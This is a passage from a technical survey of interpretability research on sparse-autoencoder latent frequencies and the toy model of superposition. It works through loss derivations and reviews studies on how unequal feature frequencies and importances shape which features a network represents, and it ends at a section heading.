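At the other end of the curve, some latents, which Sun and colleagues call dense, fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. The SAE they studied most closely, for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, has about a hundred. These are a tiny part of the dictionary, but an average of at least ten fire per token. Because SAEs are meant to find sparse features, some researchers have treated dense latents as training failures and added penalties to remove them.

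Sun and colleagues tested this view by removing the directions of the dense latents from the network's activations and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Something in the activations therefore causes dense latents. The result was the same for SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

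Many dense latents also have recognisable roles:

- Position latents track the distance from the beginning of the text, a paragraph or a sentence.
- Meaningful-word latents, mostly in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Alphabet latents promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and make up about 20% of the dense latents in layer 25.
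- Another 40% of the dense latents in that layer lie largely in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of them changed how uncertain the predictions were.

It makes sense that such features are common, because a model needs to represent its rough position in a sentence at every token, and a large share of words are nouns or verbs. Position latents also recur across SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that the same two were always the most frequent in GPT-2 small. One fired more often later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, while the other fired more often earlier and was active on about 35%.

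The measured frequencies of these latents can still understate how often the network's features fire. Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If such a quantity is present on every token and positive half the time, the SAE has two latents that each fire on 50% of tokens, although the network has one feature with a frequency of 100%. TopK SAEs can lower the measured frequency further, because they set a latent to zero whenever k others are stronger. Gao and colleagues suspect this happens to the position latents.

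Opposite pairs may also have more than one cause. Gao and colleagues noticed that the less frequent latent in a pair always seemed uninterpretable, and conjectured that it only cancels spurious activity in its partner. Sun and colleagues interpret the pairs as the two halves of a real line in activation space. Changing the activations separately in each direction along that line would help show which explanation fits a given pair. If the less frequent latent only corrects its partner, its direction should have no distinct effect on the network's output.

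The removal experiment shows that the space covered by dense latents is real, but not that each latent in it is a feature. Delisle and Tan (2026) illustrate the difference in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction because of a few extremely large values. Each SAE used 38 to 106 latents jointly to reconstruct this direction. At most 2.6% of those latents had a match in a run with another seed, compared with about half of the latents across whole dictionaries.

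Removing the dominant direction would presumably eliminate these latents too, even though the direction is real and each SAE's way of reconstructing it is arbitrary. These latents are not necessarily dense, since in Llama-3.1-8B they fire almost exclusively on the first token of a text. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents have the same problem, because they may span the right space without aligning with the network's own features. They also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Repeating their experiment with several seeds and checking which individual latents recur would show which ones belong on a curve of feature frequencies.

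### Network, text or instrument

The type of SAE alone can change the curve substantially. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three types, all with 32 active latents per token. The median latent fired on 0.43% of tokens in TopK SAEs and on 1.10% in end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's output as well as its activations. The median was 0.24% in gradient SAEs, which choose which latents to activate partly by their likely effect on the output. The shape of the curve also changed, as gradient SAEs had fewer latents above 1% but more above 10%.

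SAE training might make some latents fire more often than others even when the underlying features are equally common. Ayonrinde suggests that latents that happen to fire strongly at the start get most of the early training, become more useful and so fire more often. However, SAEs preserved the network's performance less well when they had to use all their latents equally often than when they had Zipfian quotas, which counts against the inequality being purely an artefact of training. This result favours unequal frequencies over equal ones, but it does not show that Zipf's law fits better than other unequal distributions.

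A Zipfian curve could also come from the word frequencies in the text. Clavié and colleagues classified about a third of their latents as lexical, meaning that each responds to a surface form such as "bridge" in any context. Such a latent fires about as often as the word appears.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, automatic explanations of the latents scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The latents of random networks tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens. Since token frequencies are heavy-tailed, the firing frequencies of these latents should be heavy-tailed too, even though the random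 networks have learned nothing.

Random networks could therefore serve as a baseline for frequency curves. Heap and colleagues also built a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector, so the network cannot recognise repeated words. If latent frequencies were Zipfian even in this control, the SAE would be the likely source of the shape. If they were Zipfian in random networks but not in the control, repeated words would be enough to explain the shape. Only a difference between trained and random networks would be evidence about learned features. The two might differ in which latents are common, even if their frequency curves had the same slope.

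A second check uses artificial activations built from features known to fire equally often. An SAE that recovered these features correctly would produce a flat curve, so any steep decline would have to come from the SAE itself.

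## The original toy model and its assumption of equal sparsity

In a toy model, the experimenter sets the feature frequencies rather than inferring them from how often an autoencoder's features fire. Elhage and colleagues used this control to show that superposition depends on sparsity. They usually changed the frequency of all features together, and made features differ by varying their importance instead. How far their results apply to heavy-tailed frequencies depends partly on whether differences in frequency have the same effect as differences in importance.

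### The data, the model and the loss

An input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is zero with probability 1 − p_i, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Elhage and colleagues think of these numbers as the neurons of an imaginary larger network, one that has a neuron for every feature. The toy model has to compress them into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

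h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is w_i, the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back by projection, with a bias b_i added before the ReLU:

x′_i = ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + the sum, over every other feature j, of (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i)

The model represents feature i if the squared length |w_i|² is close to 1, and does not represent it if |w_i|² is close to 0. A negative bias can filter out weak interference. For a feature that is not represented, a positive bias sets the output to the feature's average value, which is a better estimate than zero.

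Training minimises the average, over inputs, of

the sum over i of I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Elhage and colleagues designed the data around the assumptions that real features are sparse, outnumber the neurons, and vary in importance. They did not also assume that features vary in frequency.

### How sparsity adds features

In the smallest demonstration, the model has two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When every feature is always present, the model gives perpendicular directions to the two most important features and ignores the rest. When each feature is present 20% of the time, the model represents four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along a shared dimension. At 10%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

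A larger version has 20 features in five dimensions, with the importance of feature i falling as 0.7^i. Without the ReLU, the model represents the five most important features at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, it does the same when all features are always present, but it represents more of them as they become rarer. The less important features start to share dimensions before the most important ones do. The results looked much the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

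To explain this, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active on an input. When features are very rare, almost every input has one active feature or none. An empty input adds to the loss only if some bias is positive. If a single feature is active with strength 1, the loss, added up over the features that could be the active one, is

the sum over i of I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))²

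plus the sum over all i and j that differ of I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second is the interference that active feature i causes in the output for feature j. A negative overlap causes no interference here because the ReLU turns it into zero, which is why opposed pairs appear first. In a linear model, negative overlaps add as much to the loss as positive ones, and representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

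Elhage and colleagues also mapped what happens to a second feature when a model has only one dimension. They varied its importance from a tenth of the first feature's to ten times as much, and varied the frequency, which was always the same for both features, from 1 down to 0.01. The model ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions along it, and the changes between these outcomes looked abrupt. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who replicated the experiment, found an exact solution for the model without biases, which showed that some of the changes are gradual.

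*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains such boundaries in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. In a related model that computes a weighted sum of squared features, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above some threshold and nothing if its importance is below 2/(k − 1) of that threshold, where k is the kurtosis of the feature values. Features between these two limits share dimensions.

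For features with frequency p and values spread evenly around zero, k is 1.8/p. The sharing range therefore covers a 17.5-fold difference in importance when p is 0.05 and a 900-fold difference when p is 0.001. Scherlis and colleagues write that capacity depends on "a mixture of importance and sparsity", but all the features in their model have the same distribution, so sparsity determines how wide the sharing range is, and only importance determines where a feature falls within it.

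### Regular shapes and plateaus

The toy model's best-known results come from experiments in which all features are equally important and equally frequent. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The squared lengths of the feature directions add up to roughly the number of features represented, so dividing 30 by this total gives the average number of dimensions per feature. This average fell as the features became rarer, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At the 1/2 plateau, which covers a wide range of sparsity, the features form pairs that point in opposite directions.

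They also defined each feature's own share of a dimension:

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / the sum, over all features j including i, of (w_i · w_j)²

A feature with a dimension to itself has a share of 1. Most shares clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement. The square antiprism in the table is a pair of parallel squares, one rotated 45 degrees relative to the other.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
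|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A model with many dimensions contains many such groups. Each group has its own dimensions, perpendicular to those of the others, so features interfere only within their group. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an opposed pair perpendicular to it, rather than a single shape that gives each feature 3/5 of a dimension. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension, and each feature in the pair gets 1/2.

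Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to minimise their repulsion. If the represented features all have length 1 and equal importance, and the biases are zero, training only has to minimise interference, which amounts to spreading points over a sphere. Regular shapes do well because the points are interchangeable. If some features are much more common than others, the points are no longer interchangeable, and the best arrangement need not give them equal shares of the space. Even for equal features, Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

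Later theory suggests that the groups could persist even without the regular shapes. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, again with equal importance and sparsity. In nearly all of them, the shares added up to about the number of dimensions, the highest total possible. They proved that whenever the total reaches this maximum, the features fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and within a group each feature's share is proportional to its squared length.

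This proof does not require equal frequencies. Within a group, the features' shares must add up to the group's number of dimensions, but they can differ. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any such division is geometrically possible, as long as no share exceeds 1. Unequal frequencies could therefore blur the plateaus and fractions without breaking up the groups.

It is less clear whether training produces such groups under unequal frequencies. The evidence that models reach the maximum comes from runs with equal frequencies, and Ivanov and colleagues also assume equal sparsity when they argue that the groups are stable during training. A brief appendix on unequal sparsity uses values from 0.1 to 0.9, so the most common features are only nine times as frequent as the rarest, a far narrower range than under Zipf's law.

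### The pentagon experiment

Elhage and colleagues reported one direct test of unequal frequencies. They trained models with five equally important features in two dimensions. They fixed the frequency of four features at 0.05 and varied the frequency of the fifth. When all five were equally common, the features formed a regular pentagon.

The other four features moved away from the fifth when it was more common than they were, and closer to it when it was rarer. These changes were gradual until the fifth feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, at a frequency of about 0.02. The best solution then changed abruptly: the model dropped the rare feature and arranged the four common ones in two pairs at right angles to each other, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

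Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. The failed runs made it possible to compare the losses of both arrangements on either side of the change. The two loss curves cross, which confirms that the model jumps from one arrangement to the other. The pentagon stops being the best solution at 2.5, but a single training run might still produce it beyond that point or produce the other arrangement earlier.

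The threshold depends on how often features are active together. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss of the toy model when every input has exactly one active feature. For six equally common features in two dimensions, a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.06874. The missing feature accounts for 0.05556, because it is active on a sixth of inputs and its mean squared value when active is 1/3. The five features in the pentagon account for the other 0.01318, so each adds about 4.7% as much loss as the missing one.

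These figures give an estimate of when the pentagon would collapse into two opposed pairs if features never occurred together. The pairs would then have no interference, and the only loss would come from the dropped feature. If the fifth feature is r times as common as each of the others, with r below 1, dropping it gives a loss of r, in units of the loss from dropping one of the others. A regular pentagon has a loss of 0.047 × (4 + r). The two losses are equal when r is about 0.2, so the pentagon would remain better until the fifth feature was about five times rarer than the rest. A pentagon that could change shape would remain better at even lower values of r.

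In the experiment, the collapse came at 2.5, and the discrepancy should come from inputs with several active features. With five features at a frequency of 0.05, about 10% of the non-empty inputs have at least two active features. Even this small overlap roughly halves the difference in frequency that the pentagon can tolerate.

### Importance as a substitute for frequency

Most of the experiments varied importance, so their results would also apply to differences in frequency if a feature ten times less important behaved like one ten times rarer. Elhage and colleagues do not compare the two, but the comparison follows from their loss function.

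Suppose first that only one feature is active at a time, always with strength 1, and that all biases are zero. Feature i is then active alone with a probability close to p_i, as long as all features are rare. When it is active, the error in its own output has weight I_i, and the false signal in output j has weight I_j. The expected loss is therefore

the sum over i of p_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)²

plus the sum over all pairs i and j of (p_i I_j + p_j I_i) ReLU(w_i · w_j)²

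If all features have frequency p and feature i has importance a_i, its own error has weight p a_i, and the interference between features i and j has weight p(a_i + a_j). Both weights are the same if all importances instead equal 1 and feature i has frequency p a_i. Every choice of W therefore has the same total loss in both cases, so the same W minimizes it.

The two cases match because errors in an important feature count for more, while a common feature interferes with others more often. The overlap between two features is the same in both directions, so the total is the same whichever of them causes the error. This result still holds when features vary in strength, provided the strengths have the same distribution for every feature.

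The result depends on varying only one of the two quantities. Suppose a common but unimportant feature has frequency 0.1 and importance 0.01, and a rare but important one has frequency 0.001 and importance 1. Frequency times importance is 0.001 for both, so the model gains equally from representing either. But the weight on their interference is about 0.1, because the common feature often disturbs the important feature's output. For two features that both have frequency 0.1 and importance 0.01, the weight is only 0.002. Ranking features by frequency times importance therefore does not determine which ones can share space.

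### What biases and joint activity change

The equivalence fails if the model has biases or if several features are active in the same input. The table gives the expected loss for an example in which feature 1 has frequency 0.05 and importance 1, and feature 2 is either ten times less important or ten times rarer. Both features have directions of length 1 and have strength 1 when active. The two rows with an overlap of 0.2 cover only inputs with one active feature. Two features with opposite directions have no loss on those inputs, so the last row covers the inputs on which both are active.

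| | Feature 2 is ten times less important | Feature 2 is ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Model drops feature 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Overlap of 0.2, no biases | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Overlap of 0.2, best biases | 0.0011 | 0.0004 |
| Opposed pair | 0.0028 | 0.0005 |

The best negative bias b_j for output j depends on how often false and true signals occur in that output. For a given W, it does not depend on the feature's importance, because I_j multiplies every error in output j. When the two features in the example are equally common, the best bias is −0.1 for both outputs, even though one feature is ten times as important as the other.

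When feature 2 is ten times rarer than feature 1, its output receives ten false signals for every true one. The best bias for that output is −0.18, which blocks nearly all the false signal. The best bias for feature 1's output is only −0.02. Because each bias suits its own feature, the remaining loss is about a third of the loss with unequal importance. These figures assume fixed directions. In training, the model can also lengthen a feature's direction to compensate for a negative bias, as Elhage and colleagues observed in the pentagon.

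Biases also break the equivalence between importance and frequency for very common features. If a feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when it is present, the best constant output for ignoring it is its average value, p_i/2, which leaves a loss of I_i (p_i/3 − p_i²/4). This loss is proportional to importance but not to frequency. For a feature of importance 1, it is 0.104 if the feature is present on half of all inputs but only 0.083 if the feature is always present, because the average value is then a better guess.

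In an opposed pair, collisions between the two features add p_1 p_2 (I_1 + I_2) to the loss. Collisions become ten times rarer if feature 2 becomes ten times rarer, but they stay just as frequent if it becomes ten times less important, and each one still destroys the signal of feature 1.

As a result, low importance is a stronger reason to drop a feature than rarity is. In the example, dropping feature 2 is better than storing an opposed pair once feature 2 is more than 19 times less important than feature 1. If feature 2 is rarer but equally important, the opposed pair is always better. For an overlap of 0.2 with the best biases, the limit is a factor of 49 for importance, and there is again no limit for frequency. Consistent with this, Scherlis and colleagues trained the toy model with six features in three dimensions and found that features still shared dimensions even when one was orders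 of magnitude more important than any other.

The pentagon model drops a feature that is only 2.5 times rarer than the rest. With five features in two dimensions, there is no spare direction for the rare one. Keeping it would break up the opposed pairs formed by the four common features, which would then interfere with one another every time they appear. The amount of interference depends mainly on how common those four are, while the benefit of keeping the rare feature depends on how common it is. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a rare feature might fit in without disturbing the common ones, so the factor of 2.5 is a poor guide to which features a large model drops.

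Repeating the pentagon experiment with unequal importance instead of unequal frequency would test this reasoning. If the pentagon stays regular, inputs with one active feature add the same amount to the loss in both versions. But lowering a feature's frequency also reduces the number of collisions, while lowering its importance does not. The pentagon should therefore collapse at a factor below 2.5 if the fifth feature is made less important instead of rarer. If it does, models probably drop more features in the experiments where importance falls as 0.7^i than they would if frequencies fell at the same rate from the same starting point.

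Joint activity matters more as the number of features grows. In a model with 400 features that are each active on 1% of inputs, four are active on average, and only about 7% of inputs have exactly one active feature. Analyzing one active feature at a time still works fairly well, because each feature interferes only with the others in its small group. In an opposed pair, for instance, when one feature is active, the other is also active only 1% of the time.

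When frequencies are unequal, that percentage depends on the feature's partner, and it can be far higher for a rare feature paired with a common one. Correlations between features would also change it. The pentagon experiment cannot show how a model pairs features when every feature has a different frequency. Jain, in a post on the forum LessWrong, and Liu and colleagues later trained versions of the toy model in which many features differ in frequency.

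## Small toy models trained with unequal frequencies

Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of only one feature in the pentagon experiment. In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems, Nanda suggested training the toy model on a mixture of fairly common and very rare features. Jain (2024) took up the suggestion in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, but used a range of frequencies instead of two classes.

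### Four pairings of frequency and importance

Jain trained models with five features in two dimensions and combined frequency with importance in four ways. The most important features were the most frequent in one set of models and the rarest in another. In a third set, Jain assigned frequencies at random. In the fourth, all features were equally important and differed only in frequency. Each set had eight models that differed only in their random seed.

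Many of these models represented three of the five features, and none represented more than four. This fits the pentagon experiment, where the best solution dropped a feature when it was rare enough. However, Jain's counts cover every seed, not just the best run, so they may include models that got stuck in a worse arrangement.

Jain then trained larger models, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, and used the Frobenius norm of W to estimate how many features they represented. The square of this norm is the sum of the squared lengths |w_i|², which gives a rough count. For the unequal frequencies, the table shows the highest norm across seeds.

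| Frequencies | Frobenius norm | Norm squared (rough number of features) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7.55 | 57 |
| Most important features are the most frequent | 4.98 | 25 |
| Most important features are the rarest | 6.60 | 44 |
| Random | 5.75 | 33 |
| Unequal, with equal importance | 6.43 | 41 |

Jain concludes that models will most likely always represent more features when frequencies are equal. The comparison cannot establish this, because Jain gives neither the frequencies nor the activation density, and nothing indicates that the density was the same in every row. For example, if the unequal frequencies fell geometrically from 1 to 0.02, about 20 of the 80 features would be active on an average input. If all 80 had a frequency of 0.02, only 1.6 would be active on average. The model with unequal frequencies would have far more interference, and could represent fewer features for that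 reason alone.

The choice of equal-frequency model is also a problem. Jain describes this model as the instance with the lowest sparsity, but it represents 57 features, and a model whose features were nearly always present would represent about 20. Its features must therefore have been fairly rare, which favours superposition.

Comparing the pairings with one another is safer, at least if Jain used the same frequencies in a different order, because reordering them doesn't change their total. The model represented the fewest features when importance and frequency fell together. A feature that is ten times less important and ten times rarer than another contributes about a hundred times less to the loss, so representing it does little to reduce the loss. When the rarest features are the most important, the two differences partly cancel and more features are worth representing. With the random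 pairing, the model represented 33 features, about halfway between the other two results.

When the most important features were also the most frequent, several of them each had a dimension to themselves, and less important features shared the remaining space. When the most important features were the rarest, every represented feature shared its space with others. The same was true, with a few exceptions, when all features were equally important. Jain's slides on the same work, *Experiments with Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a similar result for equally important features with randomly assigned frequencies.

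### The missing frequent features

The models with equally important features also failed to represent a few of the most frequent ones, although ignoring those would seem to increase the loss most. Jain could not explain this, but two readers proposed explanations in the comments.

mgfcatherall suggested that frequent features need the most room because they interfere with other features more often. A model's last bit of space might fit either two frequent features or five rarer ones, and the rarer ones could reduce the loss more in total.

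The other reader, Jake Ward, suggested that if a feature is present on nearly every input, the model can always predict it using only the bias, without giving the feature a direction. Jain found this plausible but wondered why it happened only when all features were equally important.

A model with two features and one dimension is small enough to test both ideas by hand.

### Two features in one dimension

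Suppose feature 1 has frequency p_1 and feature 2, which is rarer, has frequency p_2. The features occur independently and are equally important. When a feature is present, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If the model ignores a feature of frequency p and the bias supplies its mean, the remaining loss is, as before, the variance:

p/3 − p²/4

The loss from ignoring a feature is nearly proportional to its frequency p when the feature is rare, but it peaks at 0.111 when p = 2/3 and then falls. Ignoring a feature that is always present therefore adds as much loss as ignoring one that is present on a third of inputs.

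The model can instead store the two features in opposite directions, which causes errors only when both are present. The stronger one's output is then too low by the strength of the weaker one. The weaker one's output is zero, which is wrong by the same amount. The squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller strength, which averages 1/3. Both features are present with probability p_1p_2, so the expected loss from sharing is

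p_1p_2/3

Sharing is better than dropping feature 2 if

p_1p_2/3 < p_2/3 − p_2²/4

Dividing both sides by p_2/3 gives

p_1 < 1 − 3p_2/4

If p_1 = 0.5 and p_2 = 0.01, the loss is 0.0017 from sharing, 0.0033 from dropping the rare feature, and 0.104 from dropping the common one. With p_2 still at 0.01, sharing remains better until the common feature is present on more than 99% of inputs. If both features have the same frequency, sharing is better up to 4/7, or about 57%.

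Unequal frequencies alone therefore do not force a model to drop a feature, even when one feature is 50 times as frequent as another. Guo and colleagues make a more general version of this argument for rare, independent features. Adding a feature opposite an existing one removes a loss proportional to the new feature's frequency and adds a much smaller loss, proportional to the product of the two frequencies. So a model in which no features share space is never the best solution for such data.

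The term p_1p_2 applies only when the features occur independently. If they tend to occur together, the probability that both are present replaces it. If the rare feature appears only when the common one does, sharing gives a loss of p_2/3, slightly more than the loss from dropping the rare feature, however rare both features are.

The calculation also leaves out some arrangements, including one that Shi and colleagues point to in McGrath's exact solution for the model without biases. When two important features are common, the model can give them nearly the same direction and output a blend of the two. If both have a frequency of 0.9, the blend has a loss of 0.0975, compared with 0.27 for opposite directions and 0.3 for ignoring one feature without a bias. With a bias, ignoring one feature also gives a loss of 0.0975, so the blend no longer has an advantage.

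### When dropping the common feature is best

If sharing is too costly, the model should drop the feature with the smaller variance. This is usually the rarer one. It is the more common one only if

p_1 + p_2 > 4/3

With two features, the bias can therefore explain Jain's result only if the rarer feature is present on more than a third of all inputs and the common one on more than two-thirds.

Adding a third feature makes this easier. The table compares the losses when the common feature has frequency 0.9 and the other two each have frequency 0.3. Represented features have directions of length 1 and no bias.

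| What the single dimension stores | Loss with one rarer feature | Loss with two rarer features |
|---|---|---|
| Only the common feature | 0.0775 | 0.1550 |
| The common feature opposite a rarer one | 0.0900 | 0.1675 |
| Only the rarer feature or features | 0.0975 | 0.1275 |

If there is one rarer feature, the model should keep the common one, but if there are two, it should drop the common feature and store the rarer two in opposite directions. The rarer two seldom appear together, whereas the common feature would interfere with any feature stored opposite it in 90% of that feature's appearances. This is a simple case of mgfcatherall's argument.

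It also depends on Ward's explanation. If the bias could not supply the mean, the loss from ignoring the common feature would be 0.3 instead of 0.0975, and the model would do better to keep the feature in both columns. In this example, the model therefore leaves out the common feature both because it takes up room that other features could use and because the bias reduces the loss from omitting it.

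When two equally frequent rarer features compete with the common one, dropping the common feature is better than pairing it with one of them if

3p_1 + 7p_2 > 4

Since p_1 is larger than p_2, the common feature must be present on more than 40% of inputs. If Jain's most frequent features were much rarer than that, this account does not hold, at least in one dimension. In a larger model, dropping one frequent feature might make room for several rarer ones, which would make dropping it more favorable.

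The trained biases would show whether the account is right. With strengths spread between 0 and 1, an ignored feature with a frequency of 0.9 should have a bias of about 0.45. But training does not always find the best bias. Guo and colleagues observed that the biases of ignored features usually settle below zero. The feature's output is then always zero and the bias receives no gradient, so training cannot correct it. This adds little error for the rare features in their models, but it would triple the error from ignoring a feature with a frequency of 0.9. Repeating Jain's experiment with all biases fixed at zero would also test the account. If the bias is essential, the frequent features should reappear.

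### Why importance changes the outcome

Jain asks why this happened only when features were equally important. Part of the answer is that when the most frequent features are also the most important, ignoring them increases the loss more, so the model keeps them. But when the most frequent features are the least important, the model should drop them even more readily under both explanations. Jain says the effect did not occur when importance varied, which counts against the explanations. However, a missing feature of low importance would not have seemed strange, so Jain may not have counted it as the same effect.

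The two-feature calculation can also explain which features get a dimension to themselves. Suppose that feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I. Sharing then costs p_1p_2(1 + I)/6, because each collision causes the same squared error in both outputs. Dropping feature 2 costs I times its variance. If feature 2 is rare, sharing is better as long as

p_1 < 2I/(1 + I)

When the two features are equally important, the limit is 1, so a common feature almost never gets its own dimension when its competitor is rare. If the rare feature is one-tenth as important, the limit falls to 0.18, so a common feature present on more than 18% of inputs should get its own dimension. This matches Jain's observation that dedicated dimensions appeared when importance and frequency fell together but not when only frequency varied. Jain inferred that importance has more influence than sparsity on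 whether a feature gets its own dimension, and the calculation supports this for rare competitors.

In other experiments, both Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues found that models tended to represent the more frequent features. In one of Guo and colleagues' main settings, with 10,000 features, the most frequent was present in only about 0.5% of inputs. At such low frequencies, a feature's variance is almost proportional to its frequency, so ignoring a common feature increases the loss much more than ignoring a rare one.

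For most features in a heavy-tailed distribution, the bias therefore makes little difference. In the earlier example of 10,000 features under Zipf's law, the most common feature had a frequency of about 0.1, so a bias would reduce the loss from ignoring it by only about 8%. The reduction would reach 30% at a frequency of 0.4, which a few dense latents in language models approach.

### Power-law frequencies with a fixed compression

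Jain's models had to learn both to compress the features and to recover them. Jermyn and colleagues studied only recovery. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features into 64 numbers, and trained a network to recover all 512. The network usually had 1,024 neurons. Each neuron computed a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, added a bias and applied a ReLU. A second set of weights combined the neurons' outputs into an estimate of each feature. Training minimised the squared error, with all features weighted equally.

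They compared frequencies proportional to 1/i^1.1 with equal frequencies of 1/64, which make eight features active on average. They list the same average frequency for both, so the comparison is better matched than Jain's, but the match cannot be exact. A power law with this exponent and average would give the most common feature a frequency of 1.53, which is impossible. If that feature is always present instead, about 7.5 features are active on average. The second most common feature would then appear on 71% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 620. Only 64 of the 512 features would have a frequency above 1/64.

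Jermyn and colleagues counted how many neurons were monosemantic, meaning that they responded to a single feature. They presented each of the 512 features alone at strength 1 and recorded every neuron's output. For each neuron, they divided its largest output by the sum of its positive outputs over all features, and they counted the neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. They acknowledge that the exact threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons had ratios almost exactly equal to 1.

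The number of monosemantic neurons can differ from the number of features that have a neuron of their own. In one network trained on equal frequencies, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four features had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. A second neuron helps the network estimate a feature's strength more accurately.

Several results were the same for both distributions. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but higher learning rates produced many more monosemantic neurons and more negative biases. Starting the biases near −1 and letting them decay slowly towards zero produced many monosemantic neurons at every learning rate. The negative biases keep neurons inactive when interference produces only a weak signal.

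The difference appeared late in training, when the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising under power-law frequencies well after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which have little effect on the loss. This is plausible because the rarest 100 features account for only about 2% of all activity under the power law, compared with about 20% for any 100 features when frequencies are equal.

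Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they made all features rarer, networks learned more slowly because each feature appeared less often. The negative starting biases had mostly decayed before the networks learned most features, and fewer neurons became monosemantic, though slower decay reduced this problem.

Still, the largest networks trained on equal frequencies also appeared to gain monosemantic neurons after their loss had levelled off, though less strikingly. Rare features cannot be the cause there, so some of the late growth under the power law may also have another cause, such as neurons that already respond mainly to one feature becoming more selective. Recording which feature each new monosemantic neuron responds to would help separate the two causes. If rare features drive the late growth, most of the late neurons should respond to rare features.

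These experiments show how a network learns to read features whose directions are already fixed, but they cannot show which features a network would store. The random compression treats common and rare features alike, so the network cannot give common ones more space. The network also has 1,024 neurons for 512 features, which is enough for every feature to have its own.

A feature's frequency should also affect how strong it must be before a neuron responds to it. In networks trained on equal frequencies of 1/64, the monosemantic neurons that Jermyn and colleagues examined stayed silent until a feature's strength reached about 0.4. At a frequency of 1/256, this threshold fell to about 0.3, because an average input had two active features instead of eight, which reduced interference. A rare feature under a power law does not benefit in this way, because nearly as many other features are still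 active. A weak signal in its direction is also more likely to be false, so its threshold should be higher than that of a common feature. This prediction still needs a test, because Jermyn and colleagues examined thresholds only in networks trained on equal frequencies.

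## Power-law frequencies and the width of the model

Liu and colleagues gave all the features power-law frequencies, trained the toy model at many widths, and measured how the loss falls as the width m grows. Jain, by contrast, compared several patterns of frequencies at a single width, and Jermyn and colleagues fixed the compression in advance. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain neural scaling laws, the finding that the loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. In its simplest form, the width-dependent part of the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α_m), where α_m is the width exponent. In their toy models, α_m depends on the frequency exponent α if the model drops its rare features, but is close to 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions if the model represents all its features.

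### The data and the degree of superposition

Feature i has frequency p_i proportional to 1/i^α, scaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. The activation density E is therefore 1. Features occur independently, so a little over a third of inputs have no active feature, about as many have exactly one, and the rest have several. An active feature's strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The loss is the squared error summed over all outputs, so every feature has the same importance.

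Liu and colleagues used the same model as Elhage and colleagues, but added weight decay as a control for the degree of superposition. Weight decay, a standard training technique, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If a feature does little to reduce the loss, weight decay shrinks its direction to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues also used negative weight decay, or weight growth, which lengthens short directions so that even rare features keep a direction.

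A feature counts as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2. With enough weight decay, the number of represented features is close to the model's width m, which is called weak superposition. With weight growth, nearly all features are represented, and superposition is strong. The data and architecture are the same in both cases, so any difference in how the loss falls with width comes from the degree of superposition.

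### Loss from ignored features

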